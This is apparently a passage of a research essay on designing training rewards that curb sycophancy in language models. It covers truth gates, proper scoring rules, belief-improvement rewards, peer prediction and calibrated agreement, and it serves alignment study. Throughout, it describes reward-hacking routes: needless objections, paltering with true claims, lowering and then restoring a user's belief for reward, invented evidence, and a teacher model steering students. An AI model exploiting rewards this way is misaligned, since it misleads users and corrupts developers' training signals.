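A false reply can never earn more reward than a true one under a gate, but a model often doesn't know which reply is true. Let w be the probability that the user is wrong. Objecting earns 1.76w on average and agreeing earns 0.04(1 − w), so objecting has the higher average reward whenever w is above about 2%. A model that is 95% sure the user is right would still earn more on average by objecting, though 19 out of 20 such objections would be false.

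If the developer rewarded only correctness, the model would score highest by objecting only when w is above 50%. The developer could combine the two rules by giving a true reply 1 plus the belief shift and a false reply nothing. The threshold would then be 27%.

Limiting the size of the extra payment brings the threshold closer to 50%. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) uses a formula of this kind:

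reward = base reward + 0.1z, if the answer is correct.

Here z measures how surprising the reasoning is compared with other correct answers to the same problem, and stays between −2 and 2. If a correct answer has a base reward of 1, surprise can change the total by at most 0.2. Even if correct agreement always earned 0.8 and correct objections always earned 1.2, the threshold for objecting would be 40%. On a set of hard maths problems, adding this term raised the share that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts from 29% to 36%, so even a small reward for surprise can be useful.

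The base reward also fixes a fault in the simple gate. Under that gate, confirming a true claim the user is already certain of earns zero, the same as a lie, because it doesn't change the user's belief. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a similar combination to encourage variety. It scores every response for quality, but only responses above a quality threshold can earn a reward for being different.

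### Useful surprises in recommendations

Recommender systems, which suggest books, films or products, face a similar problem. Suggestions that resemble a person's past choices tell them little, but a surprising suggestion is no help if they dislike it. Researchers call a welcome surprise serendipity, and *Limits to Surprise in Recommender Systems* (2018) gives its two basic requirements as being surprising and being relevant or useful. *Understand your Users* (2025) cites a formula that multiplies the two:

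serendipity = unexpectedness × relevance.

*Can Large Language Models Assess Serendipity in Recommender Systems?* (2024) describes another measure, the share of recommended items that are both useful and unexpected. Under both measures, a surprising item counts only if it is useful.

Hasan and Bunescu (2023), in *Topic-Level Bayesian Surprise and Serendipity for Recommender Systems*, come closest to the divergence reward. They estimate a reader's tastes before and after each book, and measure surprise as the KL divergence between the two estimates. Their score is

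serendipity = (star rating − 3) × surprise.

Ratings run from one to five stars, and a book the reader disliked gets a negative score, which is lower the more surprising the book was. By contrast, earlier work added predicted ratings to unexpectedness, much as a truth bonus does.

The researchers tested their measure of surprise on 449 books that four people had read, 54 of which they labelled as introducing new topics. Methods based on KL divergence scored 53 to 57 at detecting these 54 books, where 100 means no misses or false alarms. Simpler methods scored about 43. This is some evidence that belief change captures what people mean by surprise, though the researchers, not the readers, supplied the labels.

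A better truth gate, suggested by Hasan and Bunescu's formula, would add the belief shift to the reward when the reply is true and subtract it when the reply is false. The average reward would then be 1.76(2w − 1) for objecting and 0.04(1 − 2w) for agreeing, so objecting would be rewarded more only when the user was more likely wrong than right. But the reward would still grow with the size of the shift, so a model that was 60% sure the programmer was wrong would get the highest average reward by making the programmer completely certain of being wrong.

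Users' star ratings could not stand in for truth either, since people may give five stars to a flattering falsehood.

### Including users who are right

The choice of training examples matters as much as the formula, because none of these rules would prevent over-correction if every user in the examples were wrong.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, avoided this by using each trivia question twice. In one version the user believed a wrong answer, and training favoured correcting them. In the other the user believed the right answer, and training favoured agreeing. A model that always disagreed would have failed half the examples. After training on 1,000 pairs of replies, sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. These figures count only agreement with users who were wrong, so they don't show how often the models rejected users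 who were right.

Pandey finds that models often detect a user's mistake and agree anyway. In twelve open models, many of the internal components that distinguished true statements from false ones also responded to mistaken users. Switching off the shared components in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed the model's accuracy in judging facts. A reward for truth could therefore often work by getting a model to use knowledge it already has.

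Vennemeyer and colleagues found that genuine and sycophantic agreement look almost identical in a model's early layers but very different in its middle layers. By altering the model's internal activity, they could increase sycophantic agreement with little effect on genuine agreement. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion. The previous section described an overlap between sycophancy and accepting corrections, but that overlap partly involved questions that models had got wrong, so the results need not conflict. Training may reduce sycophancy without causing over-correction most easily where the model already knows the answer.

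### A check that blocks wrong hints

Chang tested a method that checks a model's reasoning instead of its training data. The model solves a problem after the user suggests an answer, and a second model, which isn't given the right answer, examines the reasoning. The second model rejects the answer if the reasoning contradicts itself, does not support the answer, or relies only on the user's suggestion. After a rejection, the first model tries again, with instructions to be sceptical, ignore hints and set out its reasoning more fully.

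On 500 maths problems, GPT-5.1 with this check followed none of the wrong hints and accepted 88% of the right ones. With four other methods, it accepted every right hint but followed 8–11% of the wrong ones. If 90 of every 100 users were right, the check would stop the model from following about one wrong hint but make it reject about 11 right ones.

Those rejections did little harm in this test because the model could usually solve the problem itself. They mostly added computation. Overall accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 84–86% for the other methods. Rejecting a correct hint would do more harm where the model depends on the user's knowledge, such as when someone describes their own symptoms.

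Chang used the check to filter answers, not to train a model. If used as a training reward, it could encourage contrarianism, because it has a rule against adopting the user's opinion without good reason but none against opposing it without good reason.

### True statements that mislead

The vague warnings about threads were true, so a gate that checked each sentence would still pay 0.51 nats for them.

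*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested how well a model could persuade people of conspiracy theories using only true claims. The model refused about 15% of the time. When it complied, it was 64% as persuasive as a model without this restriction. It emphasised suggestive facts, left out context and placed true claims side by side to imply something false, which psychologists call paltering. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models distort true facts in pursuit of a goal, cites earlier research showing that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers can also affect how people interpret information.

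A developer could instead reward the model only when the user's belief moves towards the truth. Misleading a user who is right would then earn nothing, even if every sentence were accurate. But a model that couldn't tell who was right would still earn more by doubting everyone than by agreeing with everyone. Across the hundred programmers, vague warnings would earn 5.1 nats from the ten who were wrong, while agreement would earn 3.3 from the ninety who were right. If the developer also deducted shifts away from the truth, the warnings would lose about 41 nats overall.

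### Questions without an agreed answer

Any truth gate requires someone to decide what is true, which is difficult for moral debates, forecasts and personal advice. A developer could leave these questions out of training and hope that honesty about facts carries over to them. Pandey's results give some reason to doubt that it would. Agreement with contested opinions involved many of the same model components as agreement with factual errors, but those components produced almost unrelated patterns of activity in the two cases.

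Another option is to reward the model for recognising when a question has no definite answer. In one case from Chang's test, Alice presses a button and a light turns on. Would the light have stayed off if she hadn't pressed it? According to the answer key, it depends, because the story doesn't explain how the light works.

Elsewhere, Chang discusses a nearly identical case in which Bob presses a button and a machine beeps. Chang criticises GPT-5.2 for answering that it depends, because the button is the likely cause. A gate based on both judgements would reward opposite answers to nearly the same question. GPT-5.2 also gave this kind of answer in 92% of cases at this level of the test, so a reward for admitting uncertainty would need to cover plenty of questions where a definite answer is correct.

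### Graders that share the model's mistakes

Even when a question has a clear answer, the grader may get it wrong. In the earlier example of 26 disagreements between programmers and a model, 89% of the objections that passed testing were true, because the test's errors were unrelated to the model's. Suppose the grader is instead a language model that was trained on the same faulty tutorials and repeats half of the first model's mistakes. If it approves all 8 true objections and 9 of the 18 false ones, only 47% of the rewarded objections are true. Training would then reinforce the errors the two models share.

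Training can also exaggerate a grader's preferences. When Damani and colleagues rewarded a model for writing stories that an AI judge preferred to human ones, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories.

A more capable grader may not help. Chang's check tests for consistent reasoning, so it passes an answer that follows logically from a false assumption. On 100 harder problems, GPT-5.1 was right 79% of the time when another copy of GPT-5.1 checked its reasoning and 87% when the much weaker GPT-3.5 did. Chang attributes the gap to the stronger checker rejecting valid reasoning, but with so few problems it could be due to chance.

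The safest grader gets its evidence from an independent source. For the programmer's question, the grader could be a program that calls the function from several threads and checks for corrupted data. A faulty tutorial cannot change the result, provided the model cannot edit the test.

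## Paying for improvement in the accuracy of the user's belief

A truth gate checks the assistant's reply rather than the user's belief, so a misleading reply made of true sentences can pass it. A developer could instead score the accuracy of the user's probability before and after the reply, and reward the assistant for the difference. This improvement reward works only with a score that doesn't encourage exaggeration.

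### Scores that favour honest probabilities

The simplest score is the probability a person gives to the right answer, so someone who gives 70% to a true claim scores 0.70. But this score rewards overconfidence. If the evidence makes a claim 60% likely, a person who states 60% averages 0.52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one who states 100% averages 0.60.

The logarithmic score from the earlier calculations avoids this because it is a proper scoring rule, under which honesty gives the best average score. The Brier score is another. If q is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false, then

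logarithmic score = ln q if y = 1, or ln(1 − q) if y = 0

Brier score = −(q − y)².

Higher is better for both. Many researchers leave out the minus sign in the Brier score, which turns it into a penalty.

To see that the Brier score is proper, let t be the probability that the evidence supports. The average score is

−t(1 − q)² − (1 − t)q² = −(q − t)² − t(1 − t).

Only the term −(q − t)² depends on what the person states, and it is highest when q = t. Under the logarithmic score, stating q instead of t lowers the average score by KL(t ‖ q), which is zero only when q = t.

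Each scoring rule has a matching measure of uncertainty, the average penalty expected by someone who reports their belief honestly. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) pairs the logarithmic score with entropy and the Brier score with Gini impurity, which for a yes-or-no claim is proportional to p(1 − p). The test for movement without information used the same two measures.

### What the assistant earns

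The improvement reward is

reward = S(posterior, outcome) − S(prior, outcome),

where S is a proper score. The table uses the logarithmic score for a user who starts at 70%.

| Change in belief | Divergence reward (KL) | Improvement if the claim is true | Improvement if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 90% | 0.12 | +0.25 | −1.10 |
| 70% to 40% | 0.19 | −0.56 | +0.69 |

If the claim is true, the assistant receives a reward of 0.25 for justified confirmation and -0.56 for creating doubt. The divergence reward would have been higher for creating doubt than for confirming the claim.

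The improvement reward also removes the incentive to object when the programmer is probably right. Under the truth gate, a model that was 95% sure the programmer was right earned more by objecting, because false objections were not penalized. Now an objection that lowers the programmer's confidence from 90% to 10% earns 2.20 if the programmer is wrong and loses 2.20 if the programmer is right. For a model that is 95% sure the programmer is right, that objection loses 1.98 on average. The best reply raises the programmer's confidence to 95% and earns about 0.02 on average.

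### Why the prior doesn't affect the choice of reply

The assistant cannot change what the user believed before it replied. If one reply would leave the user at q₁ and another at q₂, the difference between their rewards is

[S(q₁, y) − S(p, y)] − [S(q₂, y) − S(p, y)] = S(q₁, y) − S(q₂, y),

and the prior p has dropped out. For a given question, the best reply is therefore the one that makes the user's final belief most accurate on average.

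This makes the reward much easier to compute. Because GRPO compares replies to the same question, an error in the estimated prior cancels out, as long as the developer uses the same estimate for every reply in the group. The assistant then can't gain reward by correcting a belief the user never held.

The prior still matters when the assistant can choose what to talk about. An assistant scored only on final accuracy would do best by discussing things its users already know. A user who is 99% sure of a true claim scores −0.01, almost the maximum, while a user whose confidence the assistant has raised from 10% to 60% scores only −0.51. Subtracting the prior's score rewards the assistant for the improvement instead. It then scores 1.79 for helping the second user and can score at most 0.01 with the first.

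But trivia still earns a large reward. Telling the programmer that the library first came out on a Tuesday improves their score by 1.94, nearly as much as the 2.20 for exposing the bug. To avoid this, the developer could choose the questions in advance or score the user's decisions. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) notes that every decision problem has its own proper scoring rule, which scores a belief by the value of the action it leads to. The programmer adds a lock unless they are at least 80% sure the function is safe, so leaving the lock out would score 0.2 if the function is safe and −0.8 if it isn't, while adding it would score zero. This rule gives no reward for trivia, but also none for a correction from 90% to 81%, because the programmer leaves the lock out either way. Adding a small logarithmic score would reward such corrections, but it would also reward trivia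 a little.

### Why moving a user away and back earns nothing

In a longer conversation, the developer can reward each reply for the improvement it causes. If the user's belief starts at q₀ and stands at q₁, q₂ and so on after each reply, the total after n replies is

[S(q₁, y) − S(q₀, y)] + … + [S(qₙ, y) − S(qₙ₋₁, y)] = S(qₙ, y) − S(q₀, y).

Each score in between is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. An assistant that lowers a correct programmer's confidence from 90% to 50% loses 0.59, then regains 0.59 by restoring it. If the function is unsafe, the longer swing that doubled the reward under the absolute shift now earns 2.20, the same as a direct correction.

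The economist Robin Hanson used the same sum to design market scoring rules for prediction markets. Participants take turns changing a shared probability, and each receives the score of the new probability minus the score of the one it replaced. The sponsor's total bill depends only on the first and last probabilities. If the score is logarithmic and the probability starts at 50%, the bill cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, however many people take part.

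Unlike a market, a developer may not record every change in the user's belief. An assistant could introduce an error in an unscored conversation, then earn reward for correcting it in a scored one. The developer should therefore use the user's belief from before the assistant's first message as the starting point.

Improvement rewards are differences in a potential, like the bonuses that keep agents from going in circles. The potential here is the accuracy of the user's belief. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding such differences to an agent's reward, a method called potential-based reward shaping, doesn't change which behaviour is best. For a conversation that ends, though, their guarantee holds only if the potential finishes at the same value whatever the agent does. The final accuracy of the user's belief can depend on what the assistant does, so adding the improvement reward can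 change which behaviour is best. The developer wants this effect because final accuracy is the goal, and the differences only distribute credit for it over the conversation.

Small changes to the formula can make the exploit possible again. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained models to play Twenty Questions by rewarding increases in the probability the models assigned to the right answer. Counting decreases as zero made training more stable, and the larger model won 34% of games, compared with 24% for ordinary GRPO. An assistant with that reward could repeatedly lower a user's confidence in a correct belief from 90% to 50% without penalty, then earn 0.59 each time it restored it. The game offered fewer opportunities for this because another model supplied the answers and extra turns were penalized.

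### Training on readers' forecasts

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) built the system closest to the improvement reward. They trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs that help readers make good forecasts. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text leads readers to calibrated forecasts. After reading a paragraph, a reader assigns probabilities to possible answers to a related question, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer.

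Llama first had to learn to express uncertainty. The researchers sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had another model summarise them, stating each claim with a confidence based on how often it appeared. Llama learned to imitate these summaries. During reinforcement learning, two small models stood in for the reader, one listing the answers a paragraph suggested and the other giving each a probability.

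Human readers made better calibrated forecasts from this model's text than from the text of a model trained only to be correct, and those forecasts were about as accurate or more accurate. No humans took part in the reinforcement learning stage, so this is good evidence that simulated readers can be useful. In tests with simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions.

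Expressing doubt did not always help readers find the answer. In one example, the model wrote that it was uncertain whether the racing-car designer Rory Byrne was born in Ireland or Scotland, when he was born in South Africa.

The reward contained no prior, but this does not affect which reply is chosen for a given question. However, the researchers told the readers who tested the model to ignore what they already knew, so the experiment shows how to inform someone who has no opinion. It does not show whether the model would correct a user who is wrong or leave alone one who is right.

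Later work has mostly scored models' own beliefs:

- *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method called RLCR, which rewards a model for a correct answer and adds a proper score for its stated confidence.
- *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the Brier scores of its forecasts of real events. One version gave an unreadable forecast −0.25, exactly what a forecast of 50% would earn.
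- *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that adding a reward for correct answers to the Brier score worked better than the Brier score alone. A possible reason is that correctness barely affects the Brier score when the model's confidence is low, so the model has little incentive to look for better answers.
- *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) stays closer to the wording that readers see, but it rewrites finished answers with suitable hedges and does not score readers' forecasts.

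Researchers now train search agents with almost the same reward formula. *CIGPO* (2026) rewards an agent for each piece of evidence it reads, by how much the evidence raises the log probability that a fixed language model gives the right answer. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) combined a related reward with one for the final answer, and raised a small model's score on a hard search benchmark from 7.2 to 35.6. Each step's credit depends on how much of the remaining gap to the answer it closes, so redundant searches add nothing. The full method looks several steps ahead so that a search can get credit for a useful page the agent opens later, but the credit for redundant steps then no longer cancels exactly.

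The "reader" in these systems is a fixed model that is given search results, and it is much harder to charm or mislead than a person in conversation.

### Rewarding accuracy or certainty

A developer who doesn't know the right answer might be tempted to reward certainty instead of accuracy. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the two rewards in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*. They trained a teacher model to talk with simulated students who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. After each exchange, another model estimated the student's preference, and the teacher received a reward based on this estimate in addition to its usual reward for teaching.

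The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each teacher to one without the added reward.

| Added reward | Adapting to students who like stories | Adapting to hands-on students | Teaching quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in logarithmic score | 94.5% | 53.5% | 57.5% |
| Improvement in the probability given to the truth | 94% | 56.5% | 40.25% |
| Probability given to the truth, each turn | 66.5% | 59.5% | 40.5% |
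| KL divergence between successive estimates | 66.5% | 81.5% | 33% |
| Certainty of the estimate | 0.5% | 96% | 64.75% |

The teacher rewarded for certainty steered everyone towards hands-on lessons. In one conversation, a student says they love stories. The teacher replies that it prefers hands-on learning too, and the student soon agrees that they learn best by doing things. Such steering can make the estimate more certain without making it right. This teacher also won the most comparisons on teaching quality, so a developer who looked only at those comparisons would have chosen it.

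The KL reward, which is the divergence reward applied to the estimating model's belief, did better than the reward for certainty. But among students who liked stories, the teacher trained on it lost at least 84% of comparisons with the teacher trained on each of the three rewards based on the truth. The teacher rewarded for the probability given to the truth learned to prolong conversations, because it received that reward again every turn. The teacher rewarded for improvement in the logarithmic score did not learn to do this.

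The experiment tested learning what a user is like, not correcting a user's beliefs, and it had only two types of student. Still, it directly compared these rewards in conversation, and those tied to the truth did better.

Confidence can also rise without accuracy improving when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) followed two forecasting agents as they researched 229 questions. One agent's average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, but its Brier penalty worsened from 0.176 to 0.183. The other agent's penalty fell from 0.200 to 0.160.

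Rewarding certainty is safer when the agent's arguments cannot change the computed belief. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a system that rewards a medical agent for questions whose answers reduce uncertainty about a patient's condition. The system updates its probabilities only when the agent uncovers a new finding, so repeating a question earns no reward. Giving this reward too much weight may still lead the agent to ask too many questions.

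### Late answers and lucky ones

Developers can't calculate the improvement reward until the answer is known, which sometimes takes years. To avoid this delay, they can train on questions whose answers they already know, giving the model only information from before the answer came out. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* does this for forecasting. But this training favours questions that can be settled quickly, so the assistant gets little practice on questions that take longer.

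Some outcomes depend on what the user believes. If an assistant convinces a student that they will fail an exam, the student may stop studying and fail, and the assistant would then be rewarded for having been right. A developer should exclude such claims from the reward.

The assistant can also gain reward for a bad reply, or lose it for a good one, by luck. The genuine complaint about the programmer's function justified lowering confidence in its safety from 90% to 50%, but in half of such cases the function is safe anyway and the assistant loses reward. Vague warnings earn reward whenever the function happens to be unsafe. This luck averages out only over many conversations.

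The warnings' average loss would reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance, after about 13 conversations. Groundless agreement that moves users from 90% to 95% does much less harm each time, so reaching the same threshold would take about 470 conversations. The developer needs many different questions rather than more replies to the same one, because replies to the same question all share one outcome. If the function happens to be safe, GRPO will favour agreement over a well-founded objection.

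The logarithmic score penalizes bad luck more heavily because it has no lower limit. Raising a user's confidence in a claim that turns out false from 90% to 99.9% brings a penalty of 4.61, and raising it to certainty brings an infinite one. An improvement in the Brier score always stays between −1 and 1, so training is steadier, but the score barely distinguishes 99% from 99.9%.

### Readers who believe too much or too little

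Suppose a simulated reader adopts whatever probability the assistant states. This reader would believe a lie, but under a proper scoring rule the assistant still does best by stating its honest probability. However, the assistant has no reason to explain itself, because "50%" alone gets the same reward as "50%" with a bug report and a test. A real programmer might ignore the number without that evidence.

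If the simulated user gives the assistant's answers too little weight, the reward encourages the assistant to exaggerate. Suppose the simulated programmer believes something at 90% when the evidence warrants 50%, and moves only halfway towards any number the assistant gives. The assistant must then say 10% to bring them to 50%. A real user who takes the assistant at its word would end up at 10%, which is no more accurate on average than 90%. Simulated users often differ from people in how far they change their beliefs, so the developer would have to check the results with real people, as Band and colleagues did.

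Real people can be credulous too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants argued for wrong answers to questions that participants had answered with 95% confidence on average. Their confidence moved 29 points towards the assistant's answer. If someone's confidence in a right answer fell from 95% to 66%, the improvement reward would give the assistant −0.36, while the KL form of the divergence reward would give it 0.41.

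People resisted persuasion better when they learned whether their earlier answers had been right. With that feedback, assistants that had been helpful earlier persuaded people in 67% of conversations, while those that had been unhelpful did so in 21%. Users therefore lose a defence when the right answers arrive late, and the developer also loses a reward for training the assistant.

### The right belief for the wrong reasons

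A model that knows the function is unsafe could invent a line of documentation, lower the programmer's confidence that the function is safe from 90% to 10%, and receive the same reward of 2.20 as a model that supplies a failing test. The prosecutor models that Wei and colleagues trained would similarly have lost reward for convicting the innocent, but not for inventing evidence against the guilty.

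The developer could also score beliefs about the reasons. Suppose the programmer thought there was a 5% chance that the documentation contained such a warning, and the invented line raised this to 90%. The warning doesn't exist, so the score for this belief falls by 2.25, which cancels the gain. But the developer has to think of asking about the warning, and each extra question needs its own answer.

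*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this for students who review each other's homework. A language model breaks the instructor's review into separate points, such as whether a proof's base case is correct, and checks whether the student's review agrees with each. Every point gets a proper score, and a weighted average of proper scores is also proper. The paper cites earlier evidence that when a language model judges a review as a whole, fabricated comments can raise the review's score.

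One proposed rule avoids rewarding needless objections on average. It scores only whether a report is above or below the prior. If the prior chance that a function is unsafe is 10%, raising the alarm scores 1 when it is unsafe and 0.44 when it is safe. Keeping to the prior always scores 0.50. Someone who raises the alarm about every function therefore averages the same score as someone who says nothing. But the rule gives no credit for getting the size of a correction right.

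### When there is no answer to wait for

A developer could score the user against a later, better-informed forecast f, in place of the outcome:

reward = f ln(q/p) + (1 − f) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

If the forecaster is calibrated, even given everything the assistant and user knew, this reward has the same average as the original but depends less on luck. Suppose an expert reviews the programmer's function and gives it a 20% chance of being safe. The assistant then receives a reward of 1.17 for lowering the programmer's confidence from 90% to 50%, and no one has to wait to see whether the function ever fails.

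The agent whose accuracy fell during its research shows that later forecasts are not always better. The forecaster also has to be independent of the assistant. If the assistant's claims reach the forums that the forecaster reads, the assistant could earn reward by misleading both the forecaster and the user.

Peer prediction does without a better-informed judge. It scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other people's or models' answers to the same question. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use

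score = ln P(peer's answer, given this answer) − ln P(peer's answer).

Peer prediction is the logarithmic improvement reward with a peer's answer in place of the truth. The belief being improved is that of a third model, which predicts the peer's answer. Qiu and colleagues used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier fine-tuning had made deceptive, and the model regained most of its lost truthfulness, even though the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. In their evaluation tests, ordinary AI judges did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked well across much larger gaps.

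The proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that everyone shares the same prior expectations, or that the pool of models is large and varied. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) notes that few methods have good guarantees without assumptions about how people's information is related. Having too few questions can also undermine the incentive to be honest. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who sees "yes" on every question and knows that honest reports will score zero whatever her partner does.

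Peer prediction also doesn't reveal whether a shared belief is true. If two assistants learned from the same faulty tutorial, each one's mistake helps to predict the other's. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own related reward, which draws out what a model believes rather than the correct answer.

Using a peer's answer to score a user's belief creates a further problem, because the user scores best by predicting what the peer will say. If the peer is right 80% of the time, the highest-scoring belief about a certainly safe function would be that it has an 80% chance of being safe, so the reward would discourage the assistant from proving that the function is safe. A developer who knows the peer's error rate can correct for this, but measuring that rate requires some questions with known answers.

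## Matching agreement to the chance that the user is right

A developer has to know or estimate a user's beliefs to score them. Another repair avoids this by scoring how firmly the assistant agrees. Agreement is calibrated when its firmness matches the probability that the user is right, given all the evidence, including the user's own statement. If the programmer has a 95% chance of being right about a function, the assistant should agree with little reservation. If the chance is 11%, it should disagree but make clear that it could be wrong.

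### Why a quota fails

Suppose users are right 80% of the time, and a developer trains a model to agree with 80% of them. The model could meet this quota by choosing at random which users to agree with. The table compares a model that does this with one that can usually tell which users are right. Each talks to 100 users and agrees with 80 of them.

| Model | Right users it agrees with | Wrong users it agrees with | Users who are right when it agrees | Users who are right when it disagrees |
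|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees at random | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 80% |
| Usually tells who is right | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 95% | 20% |

A model that agrees at random with four in five claims endorses four in five of the false ones. Its agreement is no evidence that users are right, because they are right equally often whether it agrees or not.

A test of calibration alone would not expose this fault. A model that told every user "there is an 80% chance that you're right" would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones. Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a random true claim gets a higher probability than a random false one, with ties counting as half. The model that always gives 80% scores 0.5, while the better model scores 0.875 if it gives 95% when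 it agrees and 20% when it disagrees.

The Brier penalty reflects both calibration and discrimination. It averages 0.16 for the model that always states 80% and 0.07 for the better one.

### How much a user's opinion should count

The user's opinion is itself evidence, and its weight depends on how often the user is right. The earlier formula for disagreements between a model and a user applies when both answers start out equally likely and the two make mistakes independently. In logarithms, it is

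log-odds that the model is right = ln(m / (1 − m)) − ln(u / (1 − u)),

where m is the model's reliability and u is the user's. If they agree, the two terms add instead.

A model that is right 95% of the time has log-odds of 2.94, and a user who is right 70% of the time has log-odds of 0.85. When they disagree, the difference of about 2.10 corresponds to an 89% chance that the model is right. The model should keep its answer but lower its confidence from 95% to 89%. Switching to the user's answer would be sycophantic, and staying at 95% would be stubborn because it ignores what the user knows. The table applies the rule to the same model and other users.

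| User's reliability | Model's confidence in its answer if the user disagrees | Model's confidence if the user agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 70% | 89% | 98% |
| 90% | 68% | 99.4% |
| 98% | 28% | 99.9% |

If the user wrote the library in question and is right about it 98% of the time, the model should usually defer to them. But a claim to expertise deserves only as much weight as the track record of people who make such claims justifies, and an expert on one library may know little about another.

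Wishful thinking makes an opinion more informative in one direction than the other. The general rule is

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(P(user says it | it is true) / P(user says it | it is false)).

A programmer who wants to finish work gives much stronger evidence by admitting that a function is unsafe than by calling it safe. Suppose this programmer calls 95% of safe functions safe, but also 60% of unsafe ones. If the model is 95% sure that a function is unsafe and the programmer calls it safe, the model's confidence should drop only to 92%. If the model is 95% sure that a function is safe and the programmer admits that it isn't, the model's confidence should drop to 70%.

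A user's agreement or disagreement is weaker evidence when the user and the model learned from the same sources. If the 95% model and the 70% user made independent mistakes, they would both be wrong on 1.5% of questions. Suppose instead that they learned from the same tutorial and are both wrong on 3%. The user's agreement then raises the model's confidence only to 96%, and disagreement lowers it only to 93%. A user who repeats what the assistant said earlier adds no evidence.

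The assistant also has to keep the user from counting their own opinion twice. Suppose it has already allowed for the 70% user's opinion when it tells them it is 89% sure they are wrong. If the user takes this as an independent judgment and weighs it against their own opinion again, they will end up only 78% sure that they are wrong. The assistant could prevent this by explaining what it knows and what it has already taken into account.

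In practice, nobody knows the exact chance that the user is right. Shapira and colleagues decline to give a universal rule for how much weight a user's confidence or claimed expertise deserves, arguing that it depends on the stakes and on the role people want the system to play. The stakes may be more useful for deciding how much the assistant should check than for estimating the chance that the user is right.

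### Agreement curves

A developer can test whether a model's agreement is calibrated by grouping replies by how firmly the model agreed, then counting how often the users in each group were right. If the model is calibrated, the firmness of its agreement in each group matches the share of users who were right. A related test varies how reliable the user seems and checks whether the model's agreement changes by the right amount.

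Shapira and colleagues ran something close to the second test. They told models that a source had been correct on a given percentage of earlier questions, then gave them that source's suggested answer, which was always wrong. The models adopted the suggestion more often as the stated accuracy rose. This is the right direction, but it doesn't show that the models gave the source the right weight, which depends on how sure each model was and on the number of possible answers. With ten options, if a source is right only half the time and its errors are spread evenly, its answer is still nine times as likely as any other.

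The same experiments suggest that models also respond to who makes a claim. They followed unsupported claims more often when the user made them than when a neutral third party did. But when the user and a more trustworthy source suggested different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source. A user's report of a lookup tool's result swayed most models nearly as much as a result directly from the tool. Trusting these reports is sensible if users are honest, but it also gives a dishonest or mistaken user an easy way to influence the model.

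### The slope of agreement

Most assistants express agreement in words rather than percentages. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured it by having language models judge what the writer of a text would pay for a bet that returns $1 if a claim is true. They did this for both the user's message and the assistant's reply, using 349 claims and more than 11,000 prompts. For each claim they then fitted

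log-odds in the reply = a + b × log-odds in the user's message.

The Pander Score is 100 times the average slope b. A score of 20 means the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's. A negative score means the model's belief moves in the opposite direction from the user's, as a contrarian's would.

In conversation, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 7, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 16 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 28. All 18 models scored higher when users gave them a task that took the claim for granted. Fable 5 rose to 19 and GLM-5.2 to 70, so a test that covered only conversations would miss much of the problem. In one such task, a user asked for signs that included an exaggerated health statistic. xAI's Grok 4.6 repeated the number, while Fable 5 wrote the signs with a corrected figure.

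Zero is a good target for these prompts because the researchers chose general factual questions and screened out messages containing new evidence, but it would be a poor one when users know things the model doesn't. For a calibrated user with independent information, the log-odds rule gives a slope of 1, or a score of 100. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a rigid model could score well on their test and still fail to respond to substantive new information, so the slope alone doesn't measure calibrated agreement.

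### Testing right and wrong users in pairs

The paired test described earlier, in which users with opposite beliefs ask the same question, can also measure how well a model tells valid claims from invalid ones if the developer counts the two separately. The random model in the first table accepts 80% of each kind, while the better one accepts 95% of valid claims and 20% of invalid ones.

The score that Bhalla and Gligorić use to compare users with opposite opinions would also expose the quota. With equal numbers of true and false claims, the random model would score 0.60 and the better model 0.13. But a model that ignores users' opinions would score zero even if all its answers were wrong, so the developer still needs to know which claims are true.

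Paired tests have a drawback for checking calibration, because half their users are right by design. If a model trained on such pairs has no other evidence about a claim, it should learn to state a 50% chance that the user is right. Among real users who are right 80% of the time, it should state 80%. A developer could use pairs to measure discrimination and a realistic sample of conversations to measure calibration.

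### A Bayesian test without right answers

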